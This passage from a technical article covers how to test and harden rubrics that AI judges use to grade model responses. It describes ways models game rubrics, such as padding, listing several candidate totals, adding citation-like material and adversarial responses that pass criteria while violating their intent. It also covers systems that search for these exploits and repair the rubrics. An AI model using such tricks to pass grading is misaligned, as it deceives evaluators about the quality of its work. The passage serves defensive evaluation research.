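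In about a third of these cases, the criterion had two or more required parts and the judge accepted a response that lacked one. In others, the judge credited a claim the response never stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Atomic assertions with explicit expected answers should make such mistakes less likely, but the study did not test this.

A weak judge and a rubric with missing criteria need different checks, because a better judge cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming by having the training judge and a stronger one grade the same responses against the same rubric. A growing gap between their scores shows that the model is exploiting the weaker judge. But both judges could give full marks to a response that places Paris in Asia if the rubric has no criterion covering that error. To find missing criteria, somebody has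 to assess some responses without the rubric.

Converted assertions are harder to game than items that only require a response to mention a topic, because the response must give a particular value. They can still be gamed, however. A response to the distributor task could list £275,000 and £375,000 as possible totals and leave management to choose. A judge that ignores extra details, as the Office Comprehension instructions require, might pass this response because it contains the required figure. The assertion should therefore require £275,000 as the response's final total.

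Yang and colleagues designed their system, RubricArmor, to find such gaps before training begins. It repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. **Attack:** one agent writes a poor response that passes every criterion. A separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect.
2. **Repair:** another agent revises the rubric to catch the defect. The system accepts the revision only if the poor response now loses points and a reviewing agent finds that the valid criteria are intact.

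In the distributor example, the attacker might produce the response that reaches £275,000 by subtracting £100,000 from the cost of financing the remaining inventory. The repair would then be to add assertions for the £125,000 and the £150,000.

Using scores from RubricArmor's rubrics to pick the better response was correct 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of response pairs. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% with the best competing method. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a response, so the concrete examples seem to matter. The rubrics hardly grew longer, which suggests that the improvement came from better criteria and not simply from more of them.

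Models trained with these rubrics also did best on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that adjusts for length or formatting. The adjusted results are encouraging because padding is a common way to game a rubric. However, RubricArmor can repair only defects that its attacker finds and its judge recognises. If the judge misreads an item the same way the converter did, the repair may strengthen the wrong assertion.

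### Keeping an expert's score beside the assertions

The main remedy is to let assertions cover what can be checked and have an expert score the rest. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* combines the two. Three AI agents each attempted 70 management consulting tasks, which produced 210 responses. Each task has about 15 yes/no checks. A former consultant also scored every response from 0 to 3 on five qualities:

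- **Data integrity:** whether the facts, figures and citations are accurate.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning is sound and deep enough.
- **Relevance and focus:** whether the response answers the question without padding.
- **Execution precision:** whether the response carries out calculations and other operations correctly.
- **Format and deliverability:** whether a client could use the result as it stands.

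The benchmark accepts a response only if it passes at least 80% of the checks, gets an average score of at least 2.5 from the expert, and has no score of zero. Of the 210 responses, 59 passed enough checks, but only 29 of those also scored high enough with the expert.

The strict threshold accounts for part of that difference. Thirteen of the 30 rejected responses scored at least 2 on every quality and failed only because their average was below 2.5. The other 17 had at least one score below 2.

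In 12 of those 17 cases, the expert scored only one quality below 2. It was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four, and format in three. Most of these low scores therefore concerned not style but accuracy or correct execution, which the 15 or so checks had not fully covered.

Across all 210 responses, the check results had a correlation of 0.80 with the expert's average scores, so the checks may be enough for comparing AI systems or finding very poor work. They are less suitable as the only basis for deciding whether a particular report is ready for a client.

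One expert scored each response, and a second reviewed the scores but did not grade independently, so it is unclear how often two experts would agree. Expert scoring brings back some of the inconsistency that assertions remove, and it requires an expert's time for every response.

Combining the layers into one number can hide the problem the second layer is meant to catch. The benchmark also reports a score out of 100, weighted equally between the checks and the expert's ratings. A response that passes every check but gets 1 out of 3 on every quality would score 67, even though the acceptance rule would reject it because each layer has its own minimum.

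For the distributor task, the assertions could check the three figures while an expert scores whether the explanation would persuade management. The expert should give that score before seeing the assertion results, since knowing that every assertion passed could lead them to overrate a weak explanation.

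## Testing a rewritten rubric before using it

An expert who also scores the responses will sometimes find a good one that the assertions rejected. By then, other people may have lost marks for the same reason. Six tests can find many such faults before anyone relies on the rubric. Checking the expected answers comes first because a wrong one would spoil every later result.

| Test | What it detects | What should stop the release |
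|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalculate a random sample of expected answers from the sources | Wrong inputs, formulas or readings of the task | Any wrong answer, until someone has found its cause and checked the other assertions it affects |
| 2. Grade correct responses that use another method, unit or rounding | Assertions that are too strict | Any failure of a response that the expert accepts |
| 3. Plant known errors in good responses and count how many the rubric catches | Assertions that are too loose, or a judge that overlooks errors | Any serious error that passes |
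| 4. Grade the same responses with the old and new rubrics, and compare both with expert labels | A change in what the item measures | Lower agreement with the experts, or a recognisable kind of good response that the new rubric rejects |
| 5. Compare the rankings of AI systems under both rubrics | A change in the conclusions people will draw | A clear reversal that the experts do not support |
| 6. Have different models convert and judge, then freeze the text and record its version | Misreadings that one model would make in both roles, and later changes to the text | The same model in both roles, or no record of the version |

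Fixing one fault can cause another, so anyone who changes an assertion should run the earlier tests again.

### Recalculating the expected answers

The auditor should work from the task and the source files, and look at the converter's answer only afterwards. A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of all expected answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

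(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Sixty answers with no errors still allow an error rate of up to 5%, and lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 such answers. If one of the 60 is wrong, the bound rises to about 8%.

The expert-level questions that Shaik and colleagues wrote have 5,414 assertions in total. If a reviewer checked a sample of 60 and found no errors, about 260 of the 5,414 could still be wrong.

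The rule assumes that errors are independent, but assertions from the same task often share an input. Sixty assertions from two tasks reveal little about the other tasks, so the sample should cover many tasks. For a single grading sheet with a few figures, an expert can recalculate them all instead of sampling.

### Correct responses that look different

The first response to grade with a rewritten rubric is the expert's own. *Rubricon*, which describes a system that writes and refines rubrics automatically, reports that expert-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly under the benchmark's expert-written rubrics. A low score here means that either the answer or the rubric has a fault, and it is better to find out which before grading other responses.

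In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) set out which differences of form should not lose marks. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has AI agents build financial workbooks from scratch. An answer is correct if it rounds to the right value at the required precision. It may give a percentage as a fraction, show a negative number in brackets, or give a cost with either sign. But an answer in thousands fails if the task asks for millions. Each of these rules suggests a response for testing the rewritten rubric.

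For the distributor task, test responses could give the total as £275k, about £0.28 million, or £22,900 a month. The monthly figure is the correct total divided by twelve and rounded, but the assertion requires an annual benefit, so the expert has to decide whether that response should pass.

Different ways of solving the task are harder to anticipate. In *Rubricon*, a model compared responses with an expert's reference answer and turned the flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risked penalising valid alternatives. It therefore helps to have someone solve the task without seeing the reference answer.

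### Planting errors

Programmers can check a set of software tests by putting bugs into a program and counting how many the tests catch, a method called mutation testing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mubric*, apply it to rubrics. They had a model compare better and worse responses to 1,000 tasks and turn the differences into 201 reusable instructions for spoiling a response. One instruction, for example, keeps the final answer but makes a reasoning step invalid. For each new task, the system then takes four steps:

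1. It writes a first rubric and, separately, a reference response.
2. It makes spoiled copies of the response, each with one defect. A model confirms that the defect is present and makes the response worse.
3. It grades the original and the copies. A defect counts as caught if the total score, or the score on any single item, falls by a set amount.
4. It revises the rubric to catch the defects it missed, and keeps the revision only if the rubric now penalises them more.

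The separate limit for single items matters in long rubrics, where failing one of 45 assertions barely changes the total.

On 703 other tasks, the resulting rubrics gave the higher score to the response people preferred in 57.3% of comparisons, versus 49.8% for the best of six other methods. This is a clear improvement on difficult material, but the error rate is still high.

The system retests each revision on the same defects that prompted it, so passing does not show that the rubric would catch new ones. A test before release should include planted errors that nobody used to write or repair the rubric.

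Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. A judge model grades 109 of the criteria in MBABench-2.0. For each of these, Poeltl and colleagues made one workbook that satisfied the criterion and one with a definite but not obvious violation. The judge graded every workbook three times and missed 3.4% of the violations. On 12 real attempts by AI agents, which experts had also graded, it missed 11.1%. The researchers had adjusted the judge after early runs on the planted examples, which may have improved its results there.

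The judge also wrongly marked 1.8% of the satisfied criteria in the real attempts as violated. At that rate, a perfect workbook would get about two false violations across 109 criteria. If the errors are independent, it would have none only about 14% of the time. MBABench-2.0 therefore requires correct final calculations but allows up to eight other violations, with a separate limit at each of four levels of importance. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a perfect workbook would pass this rule 94.6% of the time.

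For the distributor task, the planted errors should include the £375,000 total. Others could be counting a one-off £1.25 million as an annual saving, or mentioning £275,000 but settling on £225,000. The tester should write down in advance which assertion each error should cause a response to fail. Otherwise, a response might fail for an unrelated reason, and it would seem that the rubric had caught the error.

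### Comparing the old rubric with the new one

Comparing the old and new rubrics requires real responses, because invented ones reveal only the faults that somebody thought of. Experts label the responses by the original question before they see the new assertions. The same judge then grades the responses with the old rubric, the new one and, ideally, a control rubric that has edits to other clauses.

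The responses on which only one rubric matches the expert are the most informative. Suppose the old rubric matches the expert on 78 of 100 responses and the new one on 86. Only the new rubric matches on 12 responses, and only the old one on 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time. So even an eight-point gain on 100 responses is not conclusive. Reading the four responses on which only the old rubric matches the expert may be more useful than the percentage, because they may have something in common.

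Repeated runs of the judge are much cheaper than expert labels but cannot replace them. *Rubricon* tested its judge, GPT-5 mini, on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and an expert-written criterion. Across eight runs, the judge's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with an average κ of 0.943 between runs. Its κ with the experts was only 0.581, and it repeated many of the same disagreements with them across runs. Three other models did no better, at 0.556 to 0.580.

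Some of those disagreements may come from the labels or from criteria that are hard to apply. When non-experts marked 367 of the criteria again, they matched the expert labels on 64.0% (κ = 0.281), while the judge matched the expert labels on 72.5% (κ = 0.455). A second expert's independent labels would show how much agreement is realistic.

For anyone comparing AI systems, it also matters whether the new rubric changes their order. Spearman's ρ measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. With no ties, the formula is:

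ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. If two adjacently ranked systems out of five swap ranks, ρ is 0.9.

*Rubricon* ranked eight models' responses to each task under its own rubrics and under expert-written ones. The average rank correlation (ρ) between the two rankings across four benchmarks was 0.428, which was higher than for any other method it compared but still far from full agreement. A rewritten rubric should agree more closely because it starts from the experts' own items, so a similar correlation would be a reason not to use it.

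Small changes in rank may be due to chance, and collecting more responses reduces this uncertainty more than grading the same responses again. Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of responses from each AI system and graded each set three times. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large between sets of responses as between gradings of the same set.

An unchanged ranking does not show that the rubric is right. If a wrong assertion lowers every system's score by the same number of points, the ranking does not change.

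### Separate models and a frozen text

A model that both rewrites the rubric and grades with it may misread an item the same way both times. Using models from different developers for the two tasks makes this less likely.

The choice of judge can also change the scores. *Rubricon* trained a small model with its rubrics, then had three judges grade the same answers against physicians' criteria. The average score was 0.74 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 from GPT-5 mini and 0.57 from Claude Sonnet 5. All three still scored this model higher than one trained with a rival method's rubrics, by 0.027 to 0.035. Changing the judge may therefore make a fixed pass mark unreliable without changing which system scores higher.

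Poeltl and colleagues checked whether judges favoured models from their own developer and found no sign that they did. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 11.28 points below one using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with an OpenAI model as judge, and 11.58 points below with Fable 5.1 as judge. They did not test a model judging against assertions it had written itself.

After the last repair, the team should freeze the rubric's text and record its version, along with the source files, the converter, the judge and the judge's instructions. The team can grade the stored test responses again if the judge changes, but has to recalculate the expected answers if the source data change.

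### PReMISE and the trade-offs between tests

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric and its judge together as a measuring instrument, because the same judge measures something different when the rubric changes. They study reusable rubrics for many tasks, with criteria such as basing all claims on reported evidence. These rubrics have no expected answers to audit. Their framework instead measures four properties:

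- **Structure:** Three models vote on whether each criterion tests one thing, is free of contradictions, depends only on the available evidence, is concrete enough to apply, and has clear limits. The score is the average number of these five properties that a criterion has.
- **Reliability:** One measure is α among three judge models. Another is the flip rate, the share of response pairs for which at least one of five repeated verdicts differs from the majority. A third compares the results from five paraphrases of each criterion.
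- **Preference fit:** The main measure is how often a judge using the rubric picks the response that people preferred. Others include the share of criteria that apply to a typical task and the number of independent qualities the rubric measures.
- **Robustness:** A model writes responses designed to score highly while violating a criterion's intent. The fool rate is the share of these that score at least 7 out of 10 and that another model, which cannot see the score, confirms as violations.

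Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from their own system with those from five earlier methods, on four sets of human preferences. The table shows three of the earlier methods. AgentEval derives criteria from task descriptions, while Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric derive them from preferences. It also shows PReMISE's rubrics before and after repair:

| Rubric | Structure (out of 5) | α | Flip rate | Fool rate | Preferred response chosen |
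|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired for preference fit | 3.83 | 0.499 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, repaired for robustness with a limit on lost agreement | 4.39 | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |
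| PReMISE, repaired for robustness without that limit | 4.45 | 0.488 | 31.3% | 29.9% | 64.8% |

No rubric was best on every measure. Judges using Inverse CAI agreed with each other fairly well but were the easiest to fool. Judges using Auto-Rubric agreed much less but were harder to fool, partly because its criteria applied to few tasks. On one data set, only 3% of the criteria applied to a typical task.

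Repairing rubrics also involved trade-offs. Adding exceptions, score caps and similar rules cut PReMISE's fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement. Cutting it further, to 29.9%, lowered α by 0.043 from its original value. Keeping only criteria that favoured the preferred responses improved preference fit, but on one data set the share of criteria that applied to a typical task fell from 58% to 34%.

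Roy and colleagues also found that concrete criteria could be easier to exploit than abstract ones. An attacker who sees a criterion that requires evidence, for example, knows to add things that look like citations. "Is the calculation correct?" is still worth rewriting as an assertion that requires £275,000, because an answer can't satisfy that assertion just by looking well supported.

The fool rates are approximate. When three people checked 42 responses, they agreed with only 16 of the 22 that the model had called violations. The rubrics also did little to help predict preferences. When DeepSeek-V3 compared responses directly, it chose the preferred one 67.8% of the time without a rubric and 68.6% of the time with the best rubric.

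### Repairing a rubric with Rubricon

*Rubricon*'s system uses responses from a stronger and a weaker model to decide which criteria to keep. It measures each criterion by its "strong–weak edge":

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's responses − pass rate of the weaker model's responses

It refines a rubric in three stages:

1. **Select:** It writes five drafts and keeps the one with the highest average edge.
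2. **Add:** It takes missing criteria from the other drafts and checks that the rubric covers everything the task requires. It then writes deliberately weak responses, and others meant to satisfy every criterion. A model that sees only the task and the response looks for defects or omissions, which become new criteria.
3. **Prune:** It removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, and those that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

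The edge can help find a wrong expected answer. Suppose the distributor's correct total is £275,000. Four of five responses from the stronger model give that total, as does one of three from the weaker model, and the rest give £375,000. An assertion that wrongly requires £375,000 has an edge of 1/5 − 2/3, or about −0.47, so the system would remove it. An assertion that requires £275,000 has an edge of about +0.47.

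This works only if the stronger model is right more often on that point. If it usually makes the same mistake, the wrong assertion will look better than the right one. A converter should therefore send an assertion with a negative edge to an expert instead of deleting it.

The average rubric grew from 20.6 to 31.0 criteria after additions, then shrank to 26.7 after pruning. The average ρ with expert-written rubrics rose from 0.364 for the selected draft to 0.395 after the additions and 0.408 after pruning. A second round raised it to 0.428. Combining all five drafts gave 0.402 with about 103 criteria, so longer rubrics were not necessarily better.

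### The cost of testing, and what a shared rubric gives up

Testing every assertion takes a lot of work when each task has its own rubric. MBABench-2.0 instead uses one rubric of 129 criteria for all 101 tasks. Of these criteria, 93 apply to every task and 36 apply only to workbooks that need a particular feature, such as a timeline. Each task uses between 105 and 126 criteria.

Poeltl and colleagues argue that separate rubrics for each task would repeat the same core requirements, be inconsistent, and be impractical to validate criterion by criterion. With a shared rubric, they could test the judge on 109 pairs of workbooks. The same test would need about 11,000 pairs if each task had its own 109 criteria. Developing the whole benchmark, including the tasks and the judge, still took about 2,095 person-hours.

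The shared rubric still requires expected answers, which are in a separate answer key for each task. One criterion requires every answer to match the key, so in one task with 130 questions, a workbook with 129 right answers fails the criterion just as a workbook with none does. Checking the answers with separate assertions would distinguish these two workbooks.

A shared rubric also has no criteria for findings that matter in only one task, such as why the distributor's deliveries are late. Much of its score comes from general structure and formatting. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, although it would not pass.

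A compromise is to share the wording across tasks but not the values. The converter could use a template such as "The response gives a total annual benefit of [value], give or take [margin]" for many business cases. A team could then test the wording thoroughly once and recalculate the values for each task. The team would still have to check that the template measures what each item's author intended.

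### A test record for the distributor task

The record below is for an imagined rewrite of "Is the calculation correct?", and its test results are invented. Version 1.0 has three assertions, which cover the £125,000 saving, the £150,000 of extra revenue and the £275,000 total, with £212,500 also accepted as a first-year total. The calculation passes if the response satisfies all three.

| Test | What the team did | Result | Decision |
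|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected answers | Recalculated all four values, plus 60 random ones from other tasks in the same batch | None wrong, though up to 5% of the batch could be | Continue |
| 2. Correct variants | Graded 12 correct responses | 11 passed; one gave a first-year saving of £62,500 and failed the £125,000 assertion | Stop and add a complete first-year path (version 1.1); all 12 then pass, as do 6 new ones |
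| 3. Planted errors | Graded 20 responses with one error each | Caught 18; the other two offered both £275,000 and £375,000 | Stop and require a single final total (version 1.2); it catches all 20 and 30 new ones, and the 18 correct variants still pass |
| 4. Old and new rubrics | Compared both with an expert's labels for 100 real responses | Old rubric right on 78, new on 86; three of the four that only the old one got right gave a first-year total of £137,500 | Stop and add a path for delivery gains that build up over the year |
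| 5. Rankings | Ranked five AI systems on 20 responses each | Two neighbouring systems, one response apart, swapped places (ρ = 0.9) | No objection |
| 6. Models and version | Used models from different developers to convert and judge | Text not yet frozen because of test 4 | Hold the release |

The team now has to write version 1.3 and run the tests again. The fourth test needs new responses and expert labels, because the team will have written the new path to fit the old ones. The team also tested version 1.2 on only 30 new planted errors, so by the 3/*n* rule that version could still miss up to 10% of similar errors.
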